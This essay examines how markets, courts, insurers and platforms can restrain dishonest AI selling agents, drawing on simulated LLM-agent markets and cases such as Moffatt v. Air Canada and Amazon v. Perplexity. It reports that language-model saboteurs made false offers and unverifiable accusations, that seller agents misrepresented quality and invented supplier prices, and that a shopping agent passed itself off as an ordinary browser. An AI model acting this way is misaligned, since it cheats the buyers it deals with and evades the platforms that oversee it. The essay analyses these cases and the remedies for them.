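| No added mechanism | 0.07 | 1,209 |
| Repeated play with the same partner | 0.59 | included in every condition |
| Visible record of conduct | 0.23 to 0.32 | 1,105 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 1,556 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1,130 |
| Freedom to drop and add partners | not tested | 1,352 |
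| Automatic regulator with fines | not tested | 1,288 |
| Complaints to an adjudicator | not tested | 852 |
| Paying to punish others | not tested | 685 |

Ng and Shen's mediator swaps the goods directly, so neither side can take without giving. It is free to use and takes one step, whereas a contract takes several steps for each exchange. Traders completed only 2,717 trades under contracts, compared with 12,563 in the baseline. They also broke 708 of the 3,330 contracts that fell due, even though the penalty was twice the value of a unit of goods. The programmed cheats may account for some of those breaches, but contracts were already behind in the first 50 rounds, before any cheats arrived.

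In the games of Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, one vote settled the terms and payments followed automatically. The two studies are compatible if contracts work well when they take little effort to use and badly when every small exchange needs a separate contract. Ng and Shen's honest traders would mostly have delivered anyway, so they gained little from the extra work that contracts required.

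Their baseline was also much less lawless than its name suggests, because each trader had seven to nine regular partners, remembered its dealings with them and could broadcast warnings. These informal checks may explain why a public reputation score brought no further benefit. The score also started at a perfect 1.0 and fell only to 0.9 after a single theft, so it was slow to expose a cheat.

The complaints system, the closest thing to a court in any of these studies, left honest traders about 30% worse off than the baseline. A victim paid 1 unit to complain, received 3 if it won, and risked a fine of 2 if the adjudicator rejected the complaint. Few traders used it. This result is compatible with the success of liability in Erlei and Meub's market, because their rule removed the option of leaving a customer uncured, so nobody had to bring a claim. Real liability usually depends on a victim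 deciding that a claim is worth bringing.

Ng and Shen ran each condition only once, so small differences in the table mean little. In later tests, they replaced the programmed cheats with language-model saboteurs, and the first version apparently raised the honest traders' gain by 14%. Ng and Shen suggest that these saboteurs provided extra trade, but the rise may have been chance. If so, chance could also explain why contracts and reputation finished 7% and 9% below the baseline. The effects of mediation, complaints and paid punishment are larger.

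The most damaging saboteurs lowered honest traders' gain by 13%. They made tempting offers they never meant to honour, and sent private messages that combined a real trade with an accusation nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best terms for someone else. Trades between honest agents fell by more than a quarter in the 50 rounds after the first saboteurs arrived. Here, a dishonest agent could harm honest ones by misusing the warnings between buyers that are supposed to make reputation work.

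### Staking money on a claim

A warrant is money that a seller deposits to back a specific claim, such as "this product is high quality". A buyer who thinks the claim is false can pay a small fee to challenge it. The buyer receives the deposit if the challenge succeeds, and the seller gets it back if the claim was true.

*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested warrants in TruthMarketTwin, a simulated shop with ten sellers and ten buyers, all running the older model GPT-4o. A high-quality product costs $4 to make and sells for $8, and a low-quality one costs $2 and sells for $3. An honest high-quality sale earns $4, while selling a low-quality product as a high-quality one earns $6. A seller who warrants a claim stakes $8 on it, so a successful challenge turns the $6 profit into a $2 loss. If p is the probability of a challenge, a false warranted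 sale earns 6 − 8p dollars on average, which is less than the honest $4 once p exceeds 0.25. The buyer has good reason to challenge, because it pays $1 and recovers $8.

When only ratings restrained the sellers, an average of 46 out of 357 sales were false over five runs of ten rounds. When sellers could also offer warrants, 14 out of 462 were false. Buyers' total benefit almost doubled, and sellers earned about a third more.

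This is weaker evidence against ratings than it looks, because the buyers had enough money to buy every product on offer and did so, which meant a bad rating never prevented a sale. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that a seller who understood this would have lied in every listing. Such a seller would also have kept lying after warrants were introduced, leaving them off the false listings. The payoffs alone therefore can't explain why false sales fell. The sellers may have expected buyers to prefer warranted products, or they may have reacted to the description of the penalty without working out how to avoid it.

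The researchers also asked sellers hypothetical questions with two options each. Every seller said it would switch to low quality if the market were about to close for good, and 63% said they would return under a clean identity if they had many bad reviews. These answers are weaker evidence of conduct than the sales figures, but they show that the agents recognised the opportunities without being told to look for them.

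In another test, Lei and colleagues posted bad news in the sellers' message channel. With warrants available, there were no false sales after news of higher platform fees and an average of one after news of a debt crisis. After news of a price war there were eight, close to the ten that occurred with ratings alone. The researchers suggest that warrants protect less well when competition reduces the profit from honest sales. But the platform fixed all prices in this simulation, so the sellers' margins had not changed and the agents were reacting only to the message.

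The warrant design comes from an earlier staked-claims experiment by Mehta and colleagues, in which language-model sellers dealt with human buyers. As Lei and colleagues summarise it, the sellers advertised deceptively when only ratings restrained them, and warrants reduced the deception and raised honest sellers' profits. The agreement between the two experiments is evidence that the result in the all-agent market didn't come only from the habits of a single model playing both sides, since human buyers don't share those habits.

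### From small games to real trade

Agents in these studies generally behaved better when a rule blocked cheating or penalized it within the same transaction than when other agents had to remember it, complain about it or punish it later. But contracts performed badly in Ng and Shen's market despite an immediate penalty, and repeated play with a fixed partner produced almost full cooperation once the weaker models had dropped out. Regular trading partners may therefore need much less protection than strangers.

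Cheating will be harder to block under real rules, because in most of these games the software recorded whether a trader had delivered and whether a product was low quality, so an adjudicator never had to weigh conflicting stories. Each experiment also tested only a few models, and nothing is known about how a system trained for years on actual sales would respond to the same rules.

Outside a simulation, a warrant could tie up a lot of a seller's money. If only one cheated buyer in ten would successfully challenge the laptop firm, its stake on each laptop would have to exceed $400, ten times what the firm gains by lying about the battery. An honest seller with 100 laptops on the market would then have to lock up more than $40,000. Someone would also have to decide whether the battery was already worn when the laptop left the shop.

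## Contracts and legal liability

Liability worked in Erlei and Meub's simulated repair market without anyone having to bring a claim. A real victim has to find the firm responsible, prove in court what happened and collect the money.

### Who answers for what an agent agrees

Nobody can sue an AI agent, because it is not a legal person and owns nothing. The American Law Institute's Restatement (Third) of Agency (2006), a summary of case law that American judges often follow, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A firm is therefore responsible for its agent's messages much as it would be for its own letters and price lists.

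A firm can also be bound by contracts its agent makes. Almost every American state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, which the Minnesota Legislature enacted as *Automated Transactions*, two electronic agents can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. If the laptop firm's buying agent agrees to take 200 batteries from a wholesaler's selling agent, both firms are bound even if no one at either firm reviewed the deal. An agent can also form a contract with a person who knows, or has reason to know, that their actions will lead it to complete the deal. The section leaves the terms to ordinary contract law, so a buyer can still cancel a purchase that the seller obtained through misrepresentation.

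The drafters in 1999 were thinking of programs that place orders by fixed rules. Singapore's Court of Appeal considered such a program in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), after a fault on a trading platform led it to sell cryptocurrency to other traders at about 250 times the market price. The platform reversed the trades and argued that the contracts were void because the price was an obvious mistake. The court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the program, found that he had not set out to exploit anyone's mistake, and held the platform in breach. This test is harder to apply to a language model that composes its own offers, because its programmers never considered those offers.

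A firm may also object that its agent had no authority to make a promise. Mondaq's *Your Chatbot Does Not Need Authority To Create An Obligation* explains why this objection rarely settles the dispute. Even if a chatbot's promise doesn't change the terms of a contract, it may mislead a customer, who can then claim for misrepresentation. The customer may also argue that the chatbot had apparent authority, meaning that the firm's own conduct made it reasonable to believe the chatbot could make the promise.

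### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known decision on a chatbot's false statement is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Jake Moffatt needed to fly to Toronto after a grandmother died in November 2022. Air Canada's chatbot said that customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel.

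Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He wrote that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He found that Air Canada had committed negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer.

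Negligence is easier to prove than deceit against the owner of an AI agent. To prove deceit, a victim normally has to show that somebody knew a statement was false or didn't care whether it was true. If a firm's agent invents a rival quote, the firm can plausibly reply that none of its staff knew. That reply doesn't help much against a negligence claim, which depends on whether the firm took enough care over what its agent told people.

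Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages to cover Moffatt's loss, plus C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in tribunal fees. The total of C$812.02 was 25% more than the loss. Nobody suggested that Air Canada had planned the error, but such an award would only weakly deter an airline that had. If it gained C$650.88 from every passenger it misled and paid C$812.02 to each one who won a claim, misleading passengers would be profitable as long as fewer than about 80% of them won. Moffatt also had to pursue the airline for fifteen months.

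Two courts ruled on false statements by AI systems in the first half of 2026. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) describes a judgment of 9 June in which the Munich Regional Court held Google directly liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. The summaries had linked two publishers to scams and subscription traps, a connection none of the cited sources made. Google argued that users can check the sources and know AI can be wrong. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as Google's own statements.

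The Hangzhou Internet Court reached a different result in January. According to Mondaq's *Hangzhou "AI Hallucination" Case*, a chatbot gave a user the wrong address for a university campus, promised to pay ¥100,000 if it was mistaken, and suggested that the user sue. The court dismissed the claim because an AI system's promise does not express its provider's intention and so cannot bind the provider. Under this approach, a Chinese provider must warn users clearly and take reasonable technical measures, but need not guarantee correct answers.

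The Chinese and Canadian decisions may not conflict much. Neither decision enforced a chatbot's statement as a promise. Rivers ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer who had lost money by relying on what the airline's website said about its own fares. A commercial agent that describes its firm's goods is much closer to Air Canada's chatbot than to a general assistant answering a question about a university. But none of these systems was trying to take money from the person it misinformed, so the rulings leave open how a court would treat an agent that lies because lying raises its score.

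### What California and the European Union have changed

California's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) puts part of Rivers's reasoning into statute. Any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. Governor Newsom approved the bill in October 2025, and EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* gives its effective date as 1 January 2026.

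The change is small. Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, a law-firm commentary, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". The laptop firm can no longer argue in a Californian court that the model acted autonomously when it described a worn battery as nearly new. It can still argue that the description didn't cause the buyer's loss, that nobody could have foreseen the loss, or that the model's developer was partly at fault, because the statute expressly allows evidence on all three points. Buyers still have to discover the worn battery and bring a claim. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *AB 316* (2025), gives examples that include self-driving vehicles, medical diagnosis and home security, where a single error can be serious enough to justify a lawsuit.

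The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) goes further for some kinds of harm. It updates rules on defective products that date from 1985, and applies to products that enter the market after 8 December 2026. It counts software as a product, and it counts a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand as a manufacturer. Victims have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A contract cannot exclude this liability.

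The directive also makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. Once a claimant has presented a plausible case, the court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, and if the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. If technical complexity makes a defect or causal link excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that it is likely. The court must then presume it unless the defendant disproves it. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

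These rules do not cover the harm that commercial agents usually do, which keeps them from being a strong check on such agents. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for death or injury, damage to property, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. According to the preamble, pure economic loss, meaning lost money without any physical damage or lost data, is not enough for liability. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect, so being worth less than they paid does not in itself make it defective.

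| Harm | Does the new directive cover it? |
|---|---|
| A defective laptop battery catches fire and burns the buyer's furniture | Yes |
| A defective agent permanently deletes its user's family photographs | Yes |
| A defective agent deletes a firm's business records | No |
| A buyer overpays $40 for a laptop with a worn battery | No |
| A wholesaler gives a discount because of an invented quote | No |

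Customers whose shopping agents spend too much face the same gap. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses themselves, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). People who lose money can still sue under national contract and consumer law, which the directive leaves in place.

National governments have been slow to bring the directive into their own law. By June 2026 only Hungary had done so, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Germany published its new act on 27 October. According to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026), German courts will be able to order disclosure from defendants and from third parties, including software providers. If the act covers the harm, a victim could therefore seek records from the developer of the model behind a seller's agent.

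In 2022 the European Commission also proposed a directive to help people harmed by AI prove fault under national law, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, describes a parliamentary debate in October in which Socialists and Greens demanded new liability rules, while the centre-right replied that the EU already regulates AI enough. Britain is considering the narrower reform of extending strict product liability to software and AI. Its Law Commission proposed this in October, but the final report is not expected until late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026).

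### Why most cheated buyers never sue

Moffatt's claim was unusually easy to bring. The loss was several hundred dollars, the tribunal did not require a lawyer, the defendant was a famous airline, and Moffatt had kept a screenshot. The buyer of a laptop with a worn battery has lost $40, a third of what Moffatt paid in fees. Even if the buyer were sure to win and recover the fee, suing would not be worth the buyer's time if it took more than a couple of hours.

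Proof is a further obstacle, especially for suppliers. An invented quote can be unlawful in the United States. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a tenant to sue a landlord who had falsely claimed that somebody else had offered $10,000 a year for the premises. But a wholesaler that lowers its price for the laptop firm has no reason to suspect that the rival offer was invented, and even if it does, the laptop firm holds the evidence. A legal series published by Mondaq points out a similar problem in disputes over purchases, where the user, merchant, platform and payment company each hold only part of the record.

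Once a lawsuit begins, though, lying may be easier to prove against an AI agent than against a human salesperson. Opus 5.5 had written down its calculation, which let Andon Labs show that the model had invented its supplier's prices. Few human negotiators leave such a record. A court that obtained an agent's logs could also count every buyer who received the same false description. This evidence is lost if the firm deletes the logs before anyone complains, and a firm that profits from its agent's lies has little reason to keep the logs.

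The victim also has to know whom to sue. A judgment against a trading name is worthless if nobody can find its owner, and a foreign owner may ignore it.

### How much each successful claim would have to cost

Suppose the laptop firm sells 100 falsely described laptops in a month and five of the buyers claim successfully. If the court orders a refund of the $40 that each of the five overpaid, the firm pays $200 and keeps $3,800 of its $4,000 gain. The firm would have to pay $800 per successful claim to lose the whole gain, which is the $40 harm divided by the 5% chance of having to pay.

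This is the 1/p multiplier, as A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell (1998) set it out in *Punitive Damages*. If h is the harm and p the chance of having to pay for it, the part of the award above ordinary compensation, which lawyers call punitive damages, should be

h × (1 − p)/p.

For the laptops this comes to $40 × 19, or $760 per claim. Polinsky and Shavell justify the extra amount by the injurer's chance of escaping liability, so it should be zero for a firm that harms people openly and is certain to pay. Damages higher than the rule requires would also do harm, because honest firms would take wasteful precautions or leave the market.

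Many American states allow a court to triple the damages for deceptive trading. At $120 a claim, the laptop firm would pay $600 in all. Tripling removes the gain only if at least a third of the buyers claim. A multiple of 20 would conflict with constitutional limits on punitive damages. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), an Alabama buyer discovered that BMW had repainted his car before selling it as new. The company had sold 983 such cars across the country without mentioning the repairs. The jury put his loss at $4,000 and added $4 million in punitive damages, apparently by multiplying the loss by about a thousand cars. The 1/p rule would produce a similar award if only one owner in a thousand sued. The Alabama Supreme Court halved the punitive damages, and the US Supreme Court found even that amount grossly excessive. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court added that punitive damages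 of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional.

Small, concealed harms may be an exception. Later in 2003 a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 each for two motel guests bitten by bedbugs, though the jury had awarded them only $5,000 each in compensation. Judge Richard Posner reasoned in *Mathias v. Accor Economy Lodging* that someone who is caught only half the time should pay twice as much when caught. That 37 to 1 ratio is well above the 19 to 1 that the laptops would need. But the motel's managers had known about the bedbugs and rented out the rooms anyway. A court might be more lenient with an owner who never read what the agent wrote.

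Courts would also have to estimate p, although each judge sees only one claim. If the court believes that 10% of buyers claim when the true figure is 5%, it will award $400 instead of $800 and leave the firm with half its gain. The agent's logs could help here too, because the court could count the false descriptions in them and compare that total with the number of complaints.

### A seller that cannot pay

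Suppose the court calculates the damages correctly, but the seller is a shell company with $1,000 in the bank whose owner withdraws the profits every week. Five buyers win $800 each. The company owes $4,000, pays $1,000 and closes, leaving the owner $3,000 better off. Raising the damages to $8,000 a claim wouldn't reduce the owner's gain, because the company already pays everything it has. If forming a new company costs $500, the owner can start again next month and keep $2,500 each time.

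*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses this situation. A party that may cause more harm than its assets can cover treats those assets as the most it can lose. It therefore takes too little care, does too much of the risky activity, and buys too little liability insurance, since part of each premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on its victims.

Strict liability does not solve this problem, and it can be weaker than negligence against a poor defendant. If checking the agent's listings costs $300 a month and reduces the chance of a $4,000 judgment from 50% to 25%, the check is worthwhile because it saves an expected $1,000. Under strict liability, a firm with only $1,000 to lose would save an expected $250, so it would not pay for the check. Under a negligence rule, a firm that takes reasonable care is not liable. Checking would then remove the firm's 50% chance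 of losing $1,000, saving it an expected $500, so it would pay for the check. This example illustrates Shavell's finding that a negligence rule can induce proper care from parties with fewer assets than strict liability would require. The negligence rule works only if a court can tell whether the firm checked.

Courts can recover money that an owner moved out of a company to avoid paying its creditors, and they occasionally hold the owner responsible for the company's debts. But suing for either costs far more than $800. A limited company also doesn't protect an owner who personally lies to a buyer. If the owner's software told the lie, however, the owner can argue that they made no statement, so a company may protect its owner from liability for dishonest selling better when agents do the selling than when people did.

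### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

The laptop firm's misconduct consists of many small harms caused by a target rather than an order. Human employees of the American bank Wells Fargo caused similar harms on a much larger scale. The bank set branch employees quotas for selling additional accounts and cards to existing customers, and employees who could not meet them opened accounts that the customers had not requested.

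In September 2016 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau published a consent order with figures from the bank's analysis. Employees had opened 1,534,280 deposit accounts and applied for 565,443 credit cards that customers might not have authorised. About 85,000 of the deposit accounts incurred roughly $2 million in fees, and about 14,000 of the cards incurred $403,145. Fewer than one in twenty of the accounts and cards incurred any fees, and the average for those that did was about $24. Many of the other customers had no charge on a statement to complain about. The bank later raised its estimate to as many as 3.5 million accounts after reviewing a longer period.

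The misconduct ran from 2002 to 2016, and senior managers of the retail bank knew about it as early as 2002, according to the statement of facts that Wells Fargo accepted in its February 2020 settlement with the Justice Department. In December 2013 the Los Angeles Times reported on the pressure to sell, and in May 2015 the city of Los Angeles sued. When customers brought a class action that month, the bank relied on the arbitration clauses in the contracts for their genuine accounts, and a federal judge ordered them to arbitrate individually.

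The penalties were large once they came. In 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million to the Bureau, another federal regulator and Los Angeles, about 77 times the fees in the Bureau's order. It later settled customers' class claims for $142 million and paid $3 billion to resolve the federal criminal and civil investigations. The Federal Reserve capped the bank's size at its end-of-2017 level and lifted the cap in June 2025.

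The practice brought in $2.4 million in fees, so if fees had been the only motive, a less than 2% chance of paying the first $185 million would have been enough to deter the bank. The practice continued because the people who decided how to sell gained from it before anyone calculated the cost to the bank. Employees kept their jobs by meeting the quotas, managers could report growth, and investors heard that customers were buying ever more products. An AI agent that a firm scores on accounts opened is in the same position as the branch employees, except that it has no conscience and nobody to tell about the pressure.

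*How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, 2024) estimates that outsiders detect only about a third of frauds at large listed companies, and that about 10% of these companies commit securities fraud in an average year. The detection estimate is based on the 2002 collapse of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, which forced its clients to find new auditors while journalists, investors and regulators were examining them unusually closely. If those clients had been no more dishonest than other companies, the extra fraud found among them indicates how much normally stays hidden. The true detection rate would be lower still if the extra scrutiny also missed some frauds.

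The losses that Karpoff and colleagues measured would make fraud unprofitable if the chance of detection were at least one in four. At this estimate of one in three, a company gains a dollar of inflated value two times in three and loses $3.08 the other time, for an average loss of about 36 cents. The calculation is rough because the two studies cover different sets of cases. If it is roughly right, fraud loses money for the average listed company, yet one in ten commits it. Making misconduct unprofitable for the firm isn't enough to prevent it, perhaps because managers gain while shareholders lose, or because they overrate their chances of escape.

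Replacing staff with agents may also make fraud less likely to be detected, because fewer employees see what the firm tells its customers. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that employees exposed about 17% of the large American frauds in their sample, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission.

### Suing together, or leaving it to the state

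A class action addresses the problem of small sums by combining them in a single case. If all 100 monthly buyers recover their $40, the laptop firm loses its entire gain without any multiplier, because every victim is paid. But a year of false listings produces only $48,000 in damages. A lawyer working for a third of that would earn $16,000, which is unlikely to cover the work. A retailer that sells 100,000 such laptops would face a claim of $4 million, so class actions restrain large sellers much better than small ones.

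American sellers can often block class actions with a contract term that requires each customer to arbitrate alone. The Supreme Court upheld such a term in *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), in which a couple objected to paying $30.22 in sales tax on a phone advertised as free. Hardly anyone will arbitrate alone over that amount. The European Union has moved in the opposite direction. Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that every member state now has a procedure for collective consumer claims.

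A public authority can act without a victim who is willing to sue. It can buy a few laptops, test the batteries and compare them with the listings, which makes every false listing more likely to be detected. It can also order a firm to stop or to change its agent. But regulators have limited staff and choose cases that affect many people, so a shop that gains $4,000 a month may never attract their attention. Their power to recover money also varies. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that the Federal Trade Commission could not obtain refunds for consumers by going straight to court under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which had been its usual method.

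### What insurance can and cannot do

Compulsory insurance is the usual way to deal with defendants who cannot pay, and most countries require drivers to have it. If commercial agents needed it too, a shell company would have to find an insurer before it could trade, and cheated buyers could collect from that insurer. A stake serves the same purpose, but insurance ties up much less of an honest seller's money.

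Whether insurance also deters misconduct depends on what the insurer can observe. Suppose courts award the correct $800 a claim. A cheating laptop firm would then cost its insurer $4,000 a month, and an honest one almost nothing. If the insurer could tell them apart, it would charge the cheat $4,000, which would remove the gain from cheating. If it couldn't, and one seller in ten cheated, it would have to charge everyone about $400. The cheat would keep $3,600 of its gain, and the honest firm would lose a fifth of its monthly profit. To deter cheating, insurers would therefore need to inspect logs, run test purchases or raise premiums sharply after a claim.

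Some insurers already sell cover for AI errors. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes policies that Lloyd's of London launched in May 2025 through the start-up Armilla. They pay for court claims by customers or third parties harmed by an underperforming AI product. Other insurers have tried to avoid the risk. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026, and the insurer WR Berkley drew up a broad exclusion for claims related to any use of AI. A business's general liability policy may therefore not cover claims over its AI sales agent.

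Insurance covers mistakes better than profitable deception. Liability policies usually exclude deliberate fraud, and many don't reimburse a firm for wrongly obtained money that it has to return. This is sensible, because a firm that could insure its unlawful profits would have less reason to give them up. Insurers and policyholders are likely to disagree about whether an agent's invented quote counts as deliberate when no human knew about it. If insurers win, victims of a seller that can't pay will again have nobody to collect from, unless the law requires insurers to pay the victim first and then recover the money from the seller.

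### Owners who have a lot to lose

The sceptic can reply that these problems mostly concern small, hidden or short-lived sellers. A large retailer has a known address, assets that a court can seize, and enough customers to make a class action worthwhile. Its lawyers would also rather rewrite an agent's instructions than defend them in court. By February 2023, three months after Moffatt's conversation and a year before the decision, an Air Canada representative had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and had noted the problem so that it could be fixed. When a support bot at the software company Cursor invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device, a co-founder publicly disowned it.

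But those errors embarrassed the firms and gained them little. Wells Fargo also had ample assets, strict regulators and its own investigators, yet misconduct that raised its sales figures continued for fourteen years.

A well-meaning owner could find AI agents easier to supervise than employees. A bank has to supervise thousands of employees in different branches, whereas a firm can search all its agent's messages for false claims and change its instructions for every customer in an afternoon. But the firm also has to change how it scores the agent. Wells Fargo dismissed about 5,300 employees over the sales practices, but for most of the period when it was dismissing them, their successors still had quotas to meet. It abolished its product sales goals in October 2016, a few weeks after the Bureau's order.

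## Platform rules and who can enforce them

A marketplace can punish the laptop firm without going to court. The firm accepted the marketplace's rules when it opened its account, and the marketplace controls the firm's access to buyers and usually handles their payments. The marketplace can rank the firm's listings lower, hold back its earnings, demand proof of who owns the firm, or suspend its account.

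Lowering the firm's ranking deters false listings only if it cuts sales by more than two-thirds, because each false sale earns the firm three times as much as an honest one. If the marketplace halves the firm's sales to 50 laptops a month, lying about the batteries still brings in $3,000, against $2,000 for 100 honest sales.

Withheld earnings work like a stake the firm can lose. If the laptops sell for $300 each and the marketplace pays out two weeks after each sale, it holds about $15,000 of the firm's money at any time. If it kept all of this money whenever it caught the firm lying, a detection probability of 0.27 would cancel the $4,000 gain on average. But a firm that plans to close can stop selling, wait two weeks and collect everything, and many buyers won't have noticed a worn battery by then.

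Suspensions are harder to evade when platforms verify sellers' identities. Since June 2023, the INFORM Consumers Act has required online marketplaces in the United States to check the bank details, tax number and contact details of anyone who makes at least 200 sales, worth $5,000 or more in total, within a year. Marketplaces must suspend sellers who don't cooperate. Only sales of new or unused goods count, so the law doesn't cover a firm that sells only refurbished laptops.

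### What the marketplace has to know

To use these powers well, a marketplace has to know what an account did and who owns it. If its rules treat AI agents differently from people, it also has to know whether an agent is using the account. A false description of a laptop's battery breaks the rules whoever wrote it, so the marketplace can act without knowing whether an agent was responsible. Knowing that an agent wrote it still helps, because the same agent has probably described other laptops the same way.

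Under Amazon's *Business Solutions Agreement updates effective March 4, 2026*, all AI agents using its services must identify themselves as automated, follow a separate agent policy and stop if Amazon asks. Some sellers replied that they couldn't tell whether this covered the ordinary software that collects their orders. The rule also relies on owners to identify their agents honestly. An owner who plans to cheat gains nothing by doing so, and an agent that works through a browser can look much like a person using one.

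### Amazon v. Perplexity

Amazon has spent more than a year trying to keep the AI start-up Perplexity's shopping agent out of its store. In 2025 Perplexity released Comet, a web browser with an optional assistant that can find and buy products for the user. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, recounts that Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before the release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in the store, and said so again afterward.

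Much of the dispute concerns the user-agent string, a short label that a browser sends to websites to identify itself. Perplexity decided not to use a label that would have revealed when its assistant was active and let Amazon block it. According to Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot*, Amazon says that the companies agreed in 2024 to pause shopping by agents, and that Perplexity broke the agreement by disguising the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser. The companies still dispute whether Perplexity knowingly altered the label after Amazon first blocked the assistant.

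Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar Californian statute, rather than relying on its terms of service. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies until the court decides the case. She found strong evidence that Comet entered customers' password-protected accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Decoder's *Amazon gets court order blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* reports that the order barred Comet from making purchases on Amazon and told Perplexity to delete the Amazon data it had collected. The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit soon suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal.

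#### Who "accesses" the site

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. To win under the federal statute, Amazon would have to prove that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation, obtained information from it, and caused at least $5,000 in losses within a year. The panel decided the appeal on the access requirement.

When a user asks the assistant to find something on Amazon, the assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. Only the user's computer exchanges data with Amazon. The statute punishes "whoever" accesses a computer. Smith took "whoever" to mean a person or a company, and he treated the assistant as a tool. He concluded that the user accesses Amazon's computers with the assistant's help, and that Perplexity doesn't access them by receiving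 screenshots and returning instructions.

Smith also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. If Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it, and he doubted that Congress meant to criminalise people for shopping with a browser. He also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak. For example, Amazon had argued that the assistant might not choose the best price or delivery option, but users had chosen to rely on it.

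The ruling is narrow. Smith wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." He left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, such as tort, and whether it might "access" the site if new evidence showed that it had more control over the assistant. He added in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. The appeal concerned only a temporary order, so even the hacking claims could return with better evidence. According to the law firm Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, developers run a greater risk if their agents do not connect to sites through the customer's computer.

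The panel didn't decide whether an agent that hides that it's an agent has authorisation to enter, because that question arises only once somebody has "accessed" the site. The News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, had argued that a login obtained through misidentification is not authorisation. The Knight First Amendment Institute welcomed the decision, arguing that computer crime laws shouldn't penalise tools that automate people's access to their own information. Both concerns are reasonable, since a law that let websites treat every unwelcome tool as a break-in would also catch journalists and researchers, but a marketplace can't enforce rules for agents if it can't tell them from people.

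#### After the ruling

Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*).

Amazon then changed its approach and on 20 September began blocking Meta's agent, Muse. Muse's users saw a message saying that access by an unauthorised agent violates the Conditions of Use, which Amazon's customers have agreed to. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeal court. Constantin (2026) notes in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that both moves rely on contract law rather than hacking law. Amazon objects that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can't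 see passwords. It had earlier refused Amazon's request to remove the store from the service.

Perplexity asked Judge Chesney to dismiss the amended complaint. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the actions of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). Such a claim would avoid the obstacle that defeated Amazon in August, because an employee is plainly a person. By 1 December the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but allowed the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

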